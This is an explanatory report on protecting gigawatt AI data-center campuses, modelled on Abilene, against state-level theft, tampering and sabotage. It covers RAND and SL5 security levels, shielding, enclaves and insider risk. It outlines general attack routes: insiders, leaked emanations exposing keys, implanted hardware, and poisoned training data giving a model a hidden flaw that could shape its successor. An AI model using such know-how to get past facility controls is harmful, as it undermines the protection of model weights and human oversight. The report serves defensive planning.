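# Cost and feasibility of state-level physical protection at gigawatt AI campuses

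## What is a gigawatt AI campus, and what would state-level protection defend?

A gigawatt AI campus is a group of very large buildings full of computers that companies use to train and run AI models. The site can draw about one gigawatt of electricity, roughly Seattle's average demand. The first American campuses reached that size in 2026. State-level physical protection means the walls, guards, entry rules and staff checks that would keep the most capable governments' spies and saboteurs away from the equipment. It also includes measures against eavesdropping on the signals the equipment gives off.

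### Weights and the machines that run them

The most valuable thing to steal at such a site is a file containing a model's weights, the very large set of numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. Once training ends, anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable computers can run the model. The weights of the largest models take up terabytes, which is hard to smuggle out over a closely monitored network but fits on drives that a person could carry in a bag.

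The computers are mostly accelerators, chips built for the arithmetic of AI, of which Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best known. They sit in racks, which stand in rows in rooms called data halls. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a standard Nvidia rack holds 72 GPUs in a cabinet a little over two meters tall, takes up about half a square meter of floor, and draws more than 100 kilowatts. An ordinary data-center rack draws about 10 kilowatts. Air cannot carry off that much heat, so liquid flows through metal plates on the chips and passes the heat to water, which carries it to large outdoor chillers that can be counted in satellite images.

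A rival state would want the file because using a stolen model takes far fewer resources than making one. According to *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), making a model requires enormous computing power, training data and methods that are hard to develop. A thief needs only enough computing power to run the copy, plus the model's architecture (the layout of its calculations), which an expert might infer from the weights. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, compared with less than half a cent to run a model over about 750 words. Those models date from 2023, and the computing power used to train leading models has been growing about fivefold a year.

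The saving is greatest for a state short of chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, Huawei's site at Horinger, in China's Inner Mongolia region, has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the largest American site.

A thief still has to find accelerators to run a stolen copy, which stays as it was on the day of the theft while the owner trains a successor. The copy also leaves out most of the know-how behind the model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* treats that know-how as a separate problem because it sits in source code, documents and people's heads, and some of it can leak in a brief conversation.

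The objection that copied models go stale is weaker than it used to be, though. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft from a nonprofit task force of engineers and security specialists, is written for a laboratory whose models are close to doing AI research by themselves. A state that copied such a model would get much of what it needs to build the next one.

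### Abilene

The Stargate campus at Abilene, in west Texas, is a good example because its companies have published an unusual amount about it. Crusoe (2025), the developer, announced eight buildings with about 4 million square feet of floor space and 1.2 gigawatts of power. Work began in June 2024, with thousands of builders on site at a time. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, the first building was running in September 2025 and Oracle had delivered six by September 10, 2026. The last two probably started by November 1, a date Epoch infers from the pace of the earlier buildings.

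Each building has a single story. In a filing with the Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation, Crusoe described one of them as 484,960 square feet of steel frame, insulated metal panels and glass curtain wall. It estimated the cost at $292 million, or about $600 per square foot before the interior fit-out. The construction is closer to that of a high-quality warehouse than a vault. The second building's fit-out consists of four data halls and an administrative office. Chillers line the outside walls. A gas-fired power plant stands beside the second building, and a large substation connects the site to the grid.

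No single company controls all of this. Lancium provides the campus and its grid connection. Crusoe designed and built the data centers in a $15 billion joint venture with the investment firms Blue Owl Capital and Primary Digital Infrastructure, according to Fierce Network's *Crusoe starts phase 2 of 1.2 GW AI data center build*. Oracle owns the chips. OpenAI uses them as a customer, and it has the most to lose from a theft because its weights are at stake. Microsoft partnered with Crusoe for the adjacent 900-megawatt site after OpenAI dropped its plan to expand there, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026). A rule about who may enter a data hall would have to bind several firms with different interests.

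Abilene, once the largest site, now ranks third in Epoch AI's list by IT power (the power the computing equipment alone can draw), at 824 megawatts. Colossus 2 in Memphis ranks first at 1,246 megawatts. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, SpaceXAI owns the chips there and shares them with two other AI companies, Anthropic and Cursor. A campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, where Anthropic runs its models on Amazon's chips, ranks second at 1,037 megawatts. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* counts 18 buildings there, so a gigawatt does not imply any particular layout.

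Larger sites are planned. The largest in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* is Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, at 2,263 megawatts in 2028. All these figures are estimates, and Epoch expects about 80 percent of them to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Abilene's figure is more certain than most because Oracle itself gave 618 megawatts for the first six buildings.

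### The reference campus

The reference campus for all later calculations is Abilene with rounder numbers. One gigawatt is a fair label for the whole site's demand, including cooling and other overheads, provided the cooling is efficient. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that each Abilene building needs 147 megawatts, of which 103 are IT power, so eight buildings need about 1.18 gigawatts to run 0.82 gigawatts of computers. That overhead, a factor of 1.43, is high because the site cools with air in a hot climate. At the factor of 1.2 that Epoch assumes for operators such as Google and Amazon, the same computers would need 0.99 gigawatts.

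The Abilene campus has about 403,000 accelerators in 5,600 racks if its two older buildings hold as many per building as the six newer ones. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* lists 302,400 of Nvidia's B300 chips at Abilene, in entries whose dates match the six newer buildings. That makes 50,400 chips per building, or exactly 700 racks of 72. Crusoe wrote that each building can operate up to 50,000 "NVIDIA GB200 NVL72s", but it must have meant 50,000 GPUs, which is also how Epoch reads such statements. NVL72 is the name of the 72-GPU rack, so 50,000 of them would be 3.6 million GPUs and more than 5 gigawatts in one building.

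At half a square meter each, those racks cover about 30,000 square feet, less than 1 percent of the floor area. Aisles, network equipment, power gear, cooling pipes and offices take up the rest.

Epoch uses a capital cost of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, made up of $26 billion for servers and networks and $12 billion for land, buildings and utility works. At that rate, Abilene would cost $31.2 billion, including about $21 billion for servers and networks.

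Published costs per gigawatt vary widely, partly because some figures count IT power and others count power for the whole site, and partly because chip generations differ. Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* reports an estimate for Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin systems by the chairman of Foxconn, which assembles AI servers. The estimate assumes up to 3,557 racks at roughly $9.1 million each, or about 69 percent of the $47 billion. That share is close to Epoch's, although the total is much higher and there are fewer racks.

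| | Reference campus | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 1 GW for the site, of which 0.82 GW is IT power | Abilene's computers with efficient cooling |
| Accelerators | 400,000 | 50,400 per building, rounded |
| Racks | 5,600 | 700 per building |
| Buildings | 8, with 4 million square feet | Crusoe |
| Capital cost | $31 billion: $21 billion for computers, $10 billion for the rest | Epoch AI's cost per watt |
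| Yearly cost of ownership | about $7 billion, including capital spread over its useful life | Epoch AI's model, $8.5 million per megawatt of IT power |

The least certain figure is the $10 billion for everything except the computers. The joint venture's $15 billion looks too small to include the chips and is 50 percent more than Epoch's figure for the same items, so the non-computer share could be two fifths of the total instead of one third. This share matters because physical protection mostly adds to the cost of buildings, but doubling the whole $10 billion would raise the price of the campus by only about a third. Using $31 billion as the base also makes security look relatively expensive, because an extra $1 billion is 3.2 percent of the reference campus but 2.1 percent of a $47 billion one.

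### The attackers and the three aims

RAND sorted defenses into five security levels by the attacker each can stop. A system at Security Level 1 (SL1) can likely thwart amateurs. At SL2 it can likely thwart opportunistic attempts by professional hackers, and at SL3 criminal syndicates and disloyal insiders. At SL4 it can likely withstand most standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies. RAND made a weaker claim for SL5, saying that such a system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most of the handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority.

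Thiergart and colleagues describe that last attacker as the equivalent of 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of anything public, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. That maximum is about 3 percent of the reference campus's cost. RAND warned against reading too much into such budgets, because a state that has already built its tools and networks of agents pays far less for one more operation than the full cost suggests.

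A state may want to obtain the model or to deprive a rival of it, and its actions at the campus would depend on which goal it has. The defender therefore has three aims, which require different measures.

RAND's levels address theft of the weights. The loss is permanent, and the owner may not notice it because the original stays where it was. RAND listed 38 methods of attack in nine categories, most of which involve no trespassing. Preventing theft requires protecting the places where someone could read the weights or the keys that unlock them, and every path by which a copy could leave.

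Covert tampering is harder to prevent by guarding a single room. An attacker might plant a device in a server, alter the code, or poison the training data so that the finished model has a hidden flaw. Much of this can happen in a factory or on a building site before any weights arrive, so guards who start when the campus opens may be too late. Tampering would be especially damaging in the kind of laboratory that Thiergart and colleagues describe, where a compromised model could help write its successor.

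An attacker who only wants to stop the work could do so without entering a data hall, by destroying the chillers or the substation, which stand outdoors. Shielded walls around the racks would not prevent this. But destruction is impossible to hide, and the weights survive if the owner keeps a copy elsewhere. RAND left both tampering and destruction outside its scope, while the SL5 draft covers them under the usual security terms, integrity and availability.

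The amount of building work depends largely on which of these aims is chosen. The draft takes its construction rules from ICD 705, the US intelligence directive for rooms that hold the most sensitive secrets. According to Thiergart and colleagues, the rules that apply depend on whether the main fear is theft of weights and keys or also includes sabotage and the theft of research methods.

Can anyone meet conditions like these at a 5,600-rack site that several companies share and that takes less than two and a half years to build? And do the conditions have to hold across all 4 million square feet and the yards outside, or only in the halls where the model weights are?

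## What do the highest security levels require of buildings and people?

Two documents give enough detail to plan a building. The first, an appendix to RAND's 2024 report, lists measures for each security level. RAND meant the list as a benchmark and warned against treating it as a standard. RAND's levels are cumulative, so an SL5 site must also implement every measure listed for SL1 to SL4. The second document, the SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues, is meant to become a standard.

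### RAND's measures, level by level

For physical security at SL1, RAND's summary table lists only "data centers of cloud providers", so an ordinary commercial facility is enough. SL2 also requires guards, limits on visitor access, and visitor logs.

SL3 is the first level that affects the floor plan. Every path from a public space to the machines must pass at least two locked doors or staffed checkpoints. Guards must search the premises for intruders about once an hour and for planted devices about once a month. The organization that holds the weights must run this security itself or hire a high-end professional service, and may not leave it to the building's owner. At Abilene, OpenAI or its contractor would guard doors in other companies' buildings.

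These measures stop an outsider who walks in, or one who hides a device and comes back for it. They do much less against employees with valid badges, who are a large part of the problem at SL4. At that level, guards and electronic systems watch every access route, and even two people acting together cannot reach the machines without someone else's approval. Guards record every entry on paper and electronically. Nobody may bring a phone, laptop or USB stick near the equipment, and staff remove cameras, speakers and antennas and seal unused ports so that someone who gets in has little to connect to.

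SL4 also requires a separate room for the organization's hardware, out of sight of windows and away from thin walls shared with outsiders. RAND suspected that a standard cloud service could not meet its rules for isolating the weights, though a "boutique" one might. SL4 bars third parties from ever having access to the protected setup, which can be a whole data center. That rule would be even harder to meet at a shared campus such as Abilene, where the chips' owner, the building's developer and the manufacturer's technicians are all third parties to OpenAI.

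SL5 requires multiple armed guards at protected areas at all times and forbids anyone, however senior, from working on the system alone. An intelligence service that has recruited one technician must therefore also recruit a second one on the same shift or deceive the colleague who is present.

RAND also calls for staff to inspect every device on the isolated network, for example once a week, for drill holes, bugs and swapped cables. The inspections are meant to catch implants that have been brought into the building, perhaps inside a spare part. If all 5,600 racks of the reference campus were on that network, inspectors would have to finish one every 1.8 minutes, day and night, to check them all weekly. Assuming two people need half an hour per rack, the work would take 5,600 person-hours a week, or 140 full-time staff.

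Finally, any system that stores or can access the weights needs protection equivalent to that for Top Secret/Sensitive Compartmented Information (TS/SCI), the category for the most closely held US intelligence. RAND pointed to the ICD 705 specifications for some of the details and advised consulting government bodies for the rest, but said government accreditation "is not necessary".

### Red Zones

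Thiergart and colleagues start with the building because it takes the longest to change. Their task force wants laboratories to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to, which is possible only if the walls, cable routes and hardware are already suitable.

The basic unit is the Red Zone, a complete enclosure of walls, floor and ceiling that meets a subset of the ICD 705 requirements. Any system with network access to protected information must be inside one, including the racks and any researcher's workstation in a distant office.

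The walls can be fairly light. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2021), which give the construction details for ICD 705, suggest a standard wall of three layers of gypsum board on studs, with sound insulation inside. A room where classified material is left out, with no other layer of security around it, also needs steel mesh or plywood in the wall. Eight inches of reinforced concrete is listed only as one permitted way to build a vault.

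Openings are harder to secure. Under the same specifications, most ducts larger than 96 square inches need steel bars or grilles, electricity should enter at a single point, and metal pipes may need grounding or an insulating break to keep them from carrying signals out. Pipes and cables that serve other areas need special approval to cross the room. These rules suit offices. An Abilene building has far more going through its walls, because it takes in more than 100 megawatts and has to get rid of nearly all of it as heat. Thiergart and colleagues leave open how far separate Red Zones may share power, cooling and fire suppression.

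They also ban windows except where safety codes require them. Abilene's glass curtain wall could not form part of a Red Zone's boundary, so the secure wall would have to stand inside the existing shell.

The SL5 draft is stricter about doors than the government specifications. It requires every entry and exit point to have a vestibule with two interlocking doors, several forms of identification and sensors that detect a second person. This stops someone from following an employee in or using a borrowed badge. The government specifications recommend a vestibule only "when practical", mainly to block the view and muffle sound. Read literally, the draft's rule for "all" exit points would also cover fire exits, where the government uses one-way doors with a permanent alarm.

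Sensors cover the perimeter doors, and motion detectors cover the inside. Guards must respond to an alarm within 15 minutes if the secrets are locked in approved containers while the room is empty, and within 5 minutes if they are left out ("open storage"). Racks that are running a model cannot go into a safe, so the 5-minute limit would apply to data halls. The government's own rule is looser here too, allowing 15 minutes even for open storage when another layer of security surrounds the room, such as a fenced compound with controlled gates. A large campus could easily provide such a layer.

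To stop wiretaps, cables that carry traffic from the weight enclave out of a Red Zone have to run through hardened conduit with alarms, known as a protected distribution system. Ordinary SCIF rules exempt encrypted traffic, but the SL5 draft does not. If a company trains one model across several buildings, the main network between them would need this protection.

Only people in the highest of five private vetting tiers may enter a Red Zone unescorted, and two authorized people must be present at all times. Everyone else, including vendors and staff one tier down, needs a continuous escort, and someone must log what they do. On a strict reading, a manufacturer's technician replacing one part needs two company employees alongside. This is a heavy burden, but it is lighter than RAND's outright ban on third parties and still lets the manufacturer's staff repair the machines.

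### TEMPEST

Guards and locks do not stop an attacker who collects information from outside the building. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* lists leaked emanations and wiretaps alongside direct physical access and planted devices. TEMPEST is the government's name for studying and controlling these emanations. An Air Force document on SCIFs hosted by WBDG, an online library of building guidance, describes them as unintentional signals that could reveal information to someone who intercepts and analyzes them. Most are electromagnetic, but they can also be sound or vibration. The usual remedies are distance, shielding, filters on cables, and noise that masks the signal.

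Thiergart and colleagues require radio-frequency shielding around each Red Zone, dedicated power equipment so that nobody can infer activity from the electricity supply, and hardwired connections throughout. Racks in the weight enclave also need their own shielded enclosures, built to a National Security Agency specification. Those racks would sit inside two shields, and the weekly inspection would require opening the inner one.

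A leak of this kind is a poor way to steal the weights themselves, but it could expose the key that decrypts them. At an illustrative rate of 100 bits per second, one terabyte would take about 2,500 years to leak, while a 256-bit encryption key would take less than three seconds. A thief would also need the encrypted file, but a state might well get that by other means. Shielding a small key-storage room would not solve the problem, because in the draft's design every accelerator in the enclave holds keys.

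The draft does not settle the two most expensive details: which TEMPEST class applies to Red Zones, and whether the racks must meet the full shielding specification or a reduced one. The government does not shield every SCIF. Under the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's specifications, a TEMPEST specialist orders shielding where signals would still be too strong at the edge of the area the site's owner can inspect. A campus with a wide strip of controlled land around its buildings might therefore need much less shielding than an office in a city, and a blanket requirement would remove that advantage.

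### What each requirement grows with

The cost of these measures depends on four quantities, which a designer can change partly independently. The number of halls is based on an assumed four per building, as in Abilene's second building.

| Grows with | Requirements | Reference campus |
|---|---|---|
| Enclosed floor area | Walls, floors and ceilings; room shielding; motion sensors; searches for intruders and planted devices | Up to 4 million square feet |
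| Racks | Shielded enclosures; device inspections; removal of ports and radios | Up to 5,600 |
| Entrances | Vestibules; checkpoints; guard posts; alarmed exits | At least 8 if each building is one zone, or 32 if each hall is |
| People who enter | Vetting; the second person; escorts; logs | Depends on how often the equipment needs hands-on work |

The amount of room shielding a large single-story building needs depends mainly on its floor area. A square building of 500,000 square feet with 30-foot walls (an assumed height) has about 85,000 square feet of outer wall and a million square feet of floor and ceiling, so floor and ceiling make up more than 90 percent of the surface to shield.

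More and longer links between zones require more protected cable routes. Greater distances also require more guards to answer alarms within five minutes on a site with more than 90 acres under roof. Drawing the boundary tightly around each hall reduces the shielded area by leaving out corridors, offices and power rooms, but it adds entrances and protected links. One large zone per building needs fewer doors, but everyone who maintains the power and cooling equipment inside it needs vetting or an escort.

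### How far current practice is from this

*Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), from the US think tank Foundation for American Innovation, compared widely used security standards, including ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2, with the needs of a data center for training advanced models. It concluded that the standards work well in the settings they were designed for, which do not include AI training. Outside classified sites, the standards rarely recommend enough control of emanations. Laboratories and operators must therefore either treat an AI site like a traditional data center or improvise their own measures.

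An operator that takes the first course can have good locks, cameras and guards, and may meet much of SL2 or SL3. Those standards give it little reason to shield a hall or its racks. The foundation also studied the easier case, a center with one owner and one tenant, and neither Abilene nor Colossus 2 fits that description.

The US government has begun work on the technical standards for high-security AI data centers that its AI Action Plan called for, but they do not yet cover buildings. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) is a first draft, numbered SP 800-239, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) opened for comment on July 27. It covers only the computing environment and leaves the site perimeter, buildings, power and cooling controls, supply chain and staff to a separate initiative.

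NIST's draft divides a data center into four zones, for computing, storage, access and management, but these are functions of the computer system, so a builder could not use them to decide where to put a wall. The access zone also takes requests from outside customers and fetches external data, whereas the SL5 network has no outside connections. According to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, a summary by the law firm Wiley, NIST's list of threats includes insiders and tampered firmware. However, the draft has no rule on who may stand next to a rack.

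The SL5 group is prototyping mock SL5 data centers in coordination with leading AI laboratories, according to a staff profile at MATS, a research training program. Such trials could show early whether a shielded enclosure can work with a liquid-cooled rack inside that draws more than 100 kilowatts.

### Who decides that a site complies?

The National Counterintelligence and Security Center divides responsibility for a government SCIF among three roles. An accrediting official approves the design and the construction security plan before work starts, and accredits the finished room. A site security manager carries out the plan and reports any deviation to that official within three business days. A certified TEMPEST specialist reviews the plans and recommends countermeasures.

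Thiergart and colleagues let the company's chief security officer or the site security manager act as the accrediting authority, so the person who runs security on the site could also approve it. They say it is an open question whether this gives meaningful assurance.

The doubt is serious because ICD 705 leaves much to officials' judgment. They can accept a non-standard wall if it protects as well as the standard one, allow a longer alarm response, and decide which doors, windows and pipes need treatment against leaking signals. They can also consult classified lists of the technical threats in a given place. A company that applies the text without those officials and lists has only part of the standard, and would be choosing its shielding without knowing what an attacker can pick up. The specifications warn that manufacturers' claims to have built "to SCIF standards" may not be accurate,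 and make the accrediting official responsible for checking them.

However, a company seeking government accreditation needs a government sponsor, probably through a contract, to show that it needs access to classified information, according to Adamo Security's *An overview of what's required for the construction of a Sensitive Compartmented Information Facility*. A laboratory that wants to protect its own commercial model doesn't need that access. Unless the government opens another route, most sites must choose between self-certification and no certification.

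Even a sincere chief security officer may face pressure to approve a hall that costs the company money every day it stands idle. To counter this, RAND calls for two measures from SL4 up. The security team gets a veto over decisions that weaken security, and outsiders with experience of foreign intelligence services attack the system, including its physical defenses. Such tests would be a better check than internal approval. But they are better at finding unsecured doors than weak signals leaking through walls, so a private site would still need something like the government's TEMPEST specialists to find the signals.

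## How much of a campus has to be protected?

A company cannot keep the weights in one vault and let the rest of the campus work without them, although that would make protection much cheaper. An accelerator calculates with numbers in its own memory, which sits beside the processor. According to Guo and Tomlinson, accelerators keep the weights there during training. During inference, when accelerators run a finished model, they often have to load its parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights) for every token, or word or part of a word, that they produce. The weights also have to be unencrypted at that point because, according to an Anthropic paper on confidential inference, methods for computing on encrypted weights are not yet mature enough for work on this scale.

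Weights stored in a vault could not reach the accelerators fast enough. According to VentureBeat, each accelerator in Nvidia's GB300 rack can read its memory at about 8 terabytes per second, so the rack's 72 accelerators can together read about 576 terabytes per second. A network port running at 800 gigabits per second carries only 0.1 terabytes per second. Accelerators that had to fetch the weights from another room would sit idle nearly all the time.

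### A full copy in every rack

If each accelerator has 288 gigabytes of memory and the model has 5 trillion parameters of one byte each, a rack has 20.7 terabytes of memory and the model needs 5 terabytes. Eighteen accelerators, a quarter of a rack, can hold the whole model. Each of the reference campus's 5,600 racks could hold a full copy with plenty of room for working data, and a model three times as large would still fit. By memory alone, the campus has room for about 23,000 copies.

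A copy of the model takes up more racks during training, because the accelerators also store the next correction to each parameter and running averages of past corrections. At an assumed 16 bytes per parameter, the total is 80 terabytes, or about four racks. A spy who tapped a single rack then might get only part of the model. But the training software also saves frequent checkpoints, which are complete snapshots it can restart from after a failure. A checkpoint in storage is easier to steal than the contents of working memory, so the storage systems need the same protection as the racks.

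Some copies of the weights have been kept outside the data center, where physical protection of the campus does not cover them. In her talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), one of the leaders of the SL5 group, said that laboratories sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though she expected them to cut back on this.

Many racks on a campus may be training small experimental models or running older models that the company is less afraid to lose. The company can protect a smaller area only to the extent that it can keep this work separate from its most valuable weights.

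### Four possible boundaries

The table compares four boundaries on the assumption that data halls take up half of each building, which gives each of the 32 halls 62,500 square feet and 175 racks. The partial enclave covers eight halls. The inference facility is a separate building with one hall of 25,000 square feet and 70 racks, which would draw about 10 megawatts. The sizes of the partial enclave and the inference facility are illustrative and do not come from a published design. The shielded surface includes floors, ceilings and 30-foot walls.

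| | Whole campus | Hardened halls | Partial enclave | Inference facility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure floor area (sq ft) | 4 million | 2 million | 0.5 million | 25,000 |
| Surface to shield (sq ft) | 8.7 million | 5 million | 1.2 million | 70,000 |
| Racks inside | 5,600 | 5,600 | 1,400 | 70 |
| Staff for weekly device inspections | 140 | 140 | 35 | 2 |
| Who must enter | Everyone who works in the buildings | Rack and network technicians; people who service pipes and power inside the halls | The same trades, for a quarter of the racks | A very small crew |
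| Work that becomes harder | Everything, including office work and plant maintenance | Repairs; moving data between halls | Shifting racks between jobs; hands-on research with the weights | Any change of software; no training at all |
| Theft still possible through | Recruited insiders | Insiders; links between halls | Insiders; research secrets and model outputs outside the enclave | The site where the model was trained |
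| Tampering still possible through | Equipment altered before delivery | The same, and shared power and cooling | The same, and code or data from outside the enclave | A model or part altered before it arrives |
| Destruction still possible through | Outdoor chillers and substation | The same | The same | The building's own power and cooling |

Putting the secure boundary around each hall instead of the whole building cuts the shielded surface by about two fifths. Office staff and chiller mechanics no longer need vetting. The number of racks stays the same, so the company saves nothing on inspections or shielded cabinets. It also has to seal more openings, because cooling water and electricity now cross a separate secure boundary at each of the 32 halls.

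### What the SL5 draft puts in a weight enclave

Thiergart and colleagues apply the enclave rules to "covered models", meaning those that pass a capability threshold set by the laboratory. All work that touches the weights of such a model has to run inside the enclave: training, fine-tuning, inference, and research into how the model works internally. Less risky models run outside. Experiments that an AI model designs and carries out by itself also run outside, in confined environments with few privileges.

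The split exists because research depends on running new code all day, while the enclave accepts only programs that have passed testing and carry a cryptographic signature. The draft also bans interactive coding in the enclave, so a researcher who wants to look at one layer of the model has to write a program, send it for testing and signing, wait for the result, and then perhaps do it all again.

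Under the draft, if the reference campus reduced its enclave from 32 halls to 8, it would need 4,200 fewer shielded rack enclosures but just as many secure rooms. Experiments outside the enclave are still on the SL5 network, so they also have to be in a Red Zone, under the same rules for walls and staff. The campus could reach the half million square feet in the table only if the other 24 halls became Black Zones, which have no network path to protected information. The draft allows both kinds of zone in one facility, and a company could use the Black Zones for its older public models or rent them to others.

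The enclave does much more against theft over the network. A hardware limit caps how fast data can leave, so that even an undetected thief would need too long to get the weights out. Thiergart and colleagues do not specify the limit. For a 5-terabyte model to take at least a year to leak, it can be at most about 160 kilobytes per second. At four bytes per token, that is roughly 40,000 tokens per second, or 28 for each of 1,400 racks, while a rack serving customers produces thousands per second. At 10,000 tokens per second per rack, the outgoing text alone would need a connection fast enough to carry out the whole model in about 25 hours.

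The draft therefore suggests discarding the model's intermediate reasoning before sending out an answer, combining results, or sending out only the outline of an experiment and having a weaker model run it. But according to the draft, the limit works only if the weights are much larger than the necessary output. That condition seems reasonable for a laboratory using a model on its own research, but quite unrealistic for a public chatbot.

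The draft's design does not allow a public chatbot to run on a covered model, because the network has no outside connections. In the 2025 talk, Thiergart said it was an open problem whether inference could continue at all at SL5. Under the draft, it can continue for internal use. A company that wants to sell access to its best model over the internet needs a different design or a lower security level for that model.

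The draft leaves open whether an enclave must be separated by rack, room or building. With rack-level separation, an operator could put enclave racks among ordinary ones, but anyone repairing the ordinary racks would work within reach of the enclave's, and locked cabinets would have to provide almost all the protection. Room-level separation would let the enclave grow in steps of 12,600 accelerators. Building-level separation would make the steps four times as large, but it would make separate cooling much easier at a site like Abilene, where each building has its own chillers. It would also double the secure floor area of the enclave in the table if the company sealed both buildings entirely.

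The SL5 group is working on the building rules. The agenda for a July 2026 NIST workshop lists a talk by Luis Cosio, who co-wrote the draft, on "AI705", an adaptation of ICD 705 to secure work areas and emanations at AI data centers (NIST, 2026).

### Training at several sites

Some companies train one model across several sites because no single site has enough power. Guo and Tomlinson give the example of Microsoft, which joins distant data centers with dedicated fiber so that they can work on the same model almost in real time. They warn that attackers could intercept or alter the traffic on such links.

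The SL5 draft rules out this way of training. Each enclave must be in a single physical facility, and no network may connect two enclaves directly. Transfers above the outbound limit have to go on encrypted physical media, which in practice means a courier carrying drives.

Carrying data between sites by courier is difficult because the sites have to exchange it so often. In ordinary training, all the accelerators combine their corrections after every step. For a 5-trillion-parameter model with two bytes per correction, the corrections total 10 terabytes. Assuming a step takes ten seconds, two sites have to combine results 8,640 times a day. A courier can easily carry 10 terabytes in a bag but cannot make that many trips. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that sites could instead carry out reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks, and exchange their corrections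 once a day. They say that training across sites may otherwise prove infeasible.

Running a finished model at several sites is much easier. The company has to deliver the weights to each site only once per version, and 5 terabytes of weights fit on a single drive. The drive needs an escort, and the encryption key should travel separately.

The largest training run possible on the reference campus depends on whether "facility" means the whole campus or a single building. Under the wider reading, the eight buildings can form one enclave and train one model with 400,000 accelerators, compared with at most 50,400 if each building counts separately. The wider reading seems more likely, because the draft's conduit rule provides for enclave traffic between buildings. A developer would want the definition settled before laying cable.

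Thiergart and colleagues are unsure about the ban. They ask whether several encryption devices in a row could make long-distance links safe enough, and they already allow such links between other parts of the SL5 network, with two devices from different suppliers. If experts concluded that these links were safe enough for weights too, a laboratory could build several medium-sized enclaves. The present rule favors putting all the training in one very large place, which is also the easiest arrangement to disrupt with one attack.

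### A small building that only runs models

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes purpose-built SL5 facilities for models that have finished training. The design divides the system into strictly separate parts connected by data diodes, which physically allow data to flow in only one direction. A simple diode is an optical fiber with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. RAND calls for the parts to communicate through formally verified protocols, meaning protocols mathematically proven to behave as specified. The design keeps features to a minimum, which also makes such proofs more practical.

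Inference requires questions to come in and answers to go out. A one-way link for questions can keep an intruder on that side from pulling data back through it, but the answers still have to leave by another route. Whether model weights could leave by that route depends on how much data it carries and how strictly the facility checks the format of outgoing data.

RAND acknowledges that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make the design unsuitable for general use, so it recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. RAND says that proven technologies are enough to build such a center today, but it also recommends starting on detailed design and prototypes, so its claim applies to the components rather than to a finished, tested facility.

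Comer and Young (2026) reached similar choices in their slides, *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, by starting from the losses to avoid instead of from a list of controls. They describe laying out the steps of a generic data center, then cutting every step and feature it could do without. This left a custom system with fixed software, no networking, restricted deliveries of physical goods and as few people on site as possible. Its users would have to accept delays and interruptions.

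The slides conclude that adding controls to a general-purpose data center "has limited upside". If that is right, it counts against the other three designs in the table, which all start from an ordinary campus. But the slides give no measured comparison, and a team that had decided to remove networking and most of the staff would naturally find a general-purpose site hard to defend. The conclusion is more convincing for inference than for training, which needs software that keeps changing, enormous data flows and frequent repairs.

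The 70 racks in the table are little more than 1 percent of the campus, but at 10,000 tokens per second per rack, they could give 10,000 simultaneous users 70 tokens per second each, which is faster than anyone reads. That might be enough for an intelligence agency or an emergency service, but not for a public service with hundreds of millions of users.

Nevo similarly recommends starting with small government-backed pilots that support inference but not pretraining (the first and largest stage of training), then building full-scale sites if the pilots succeed. The pilots could also house models in an emergency if they are found after training to need the highest protection. Moving a model there would prevent later thefts but would not recover a copy that a spy had already taken from the training site. A laboratory that expects to build a dangerous model therefore has to protect the training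 halls before it knows how the model will turn out.

### Should the whole campus meet one standard?

One reason to protect more than the halls is that they depend on power and cooling equipment elsewhere on the site. Guo and Tomlinson list attacks on power and cooling as a way to deny service, and warn of power and heat attacks at sites shared by several tenants. At the NIST workshop, the firm SMET.ai had a talk on defending the mechanical, electrical and plumbing systems of AI sites together with their computers. A 2025 report warned that China makes many of the generators and transformers such sites need and could delay replacements after an attack, according to TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*.

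Thiergart thinks sabotage will matter more as AI takes over AI research. If two countries are close and progress is accelerating, one might permanently lose the lead after an interruption of weeks, and subtle damage that slows the work for months could be worse than an explosion. On this view, the pump room needs as much protection as the data hall.

A campus also needs protection against sabotage, and distance from the fence, barriers, guards, control systems with no outside connection, spare transformers and a second site would all provide more of it than shielded walls. Applying one standard to the whole campus would shield two million square feet of offices, corridors and plant rooms against eavesdropping, but the easiest targets for sabotage would still be outdoors, outside the shielding.

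The risk from insiders is a better argument for a wide boundary. Electricians, cleaners and technicians move between areas, and so do ladders, test equipment and spare parts. A spy could alter a replacement server in an ordinary storeroom and wait for an honest colleague to carry it into the enclave. This becomes harder if the enclave's rules also apply to the storeroom, loading dock and ordinary halls.

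A narrower remedy is to give the enclave its own spare parts, tools and crew, and to inspect whatever crosses the wall. This requires duplicate stocks and some idle technicians, but the extra staff are few compared with the whole campus workforce. A larger boundary would also bring in more people whom a foreign service might recruit. Suppose one person in a thousand would work for such a service. A site that gives 1,000 people access then has a 63 percent chance of including at least one of them, compared with 10 percent for a site that gives access to 100. The two-person rule lowers the risk in both cases, but the smaller group is also much easier to vet and watch closely.

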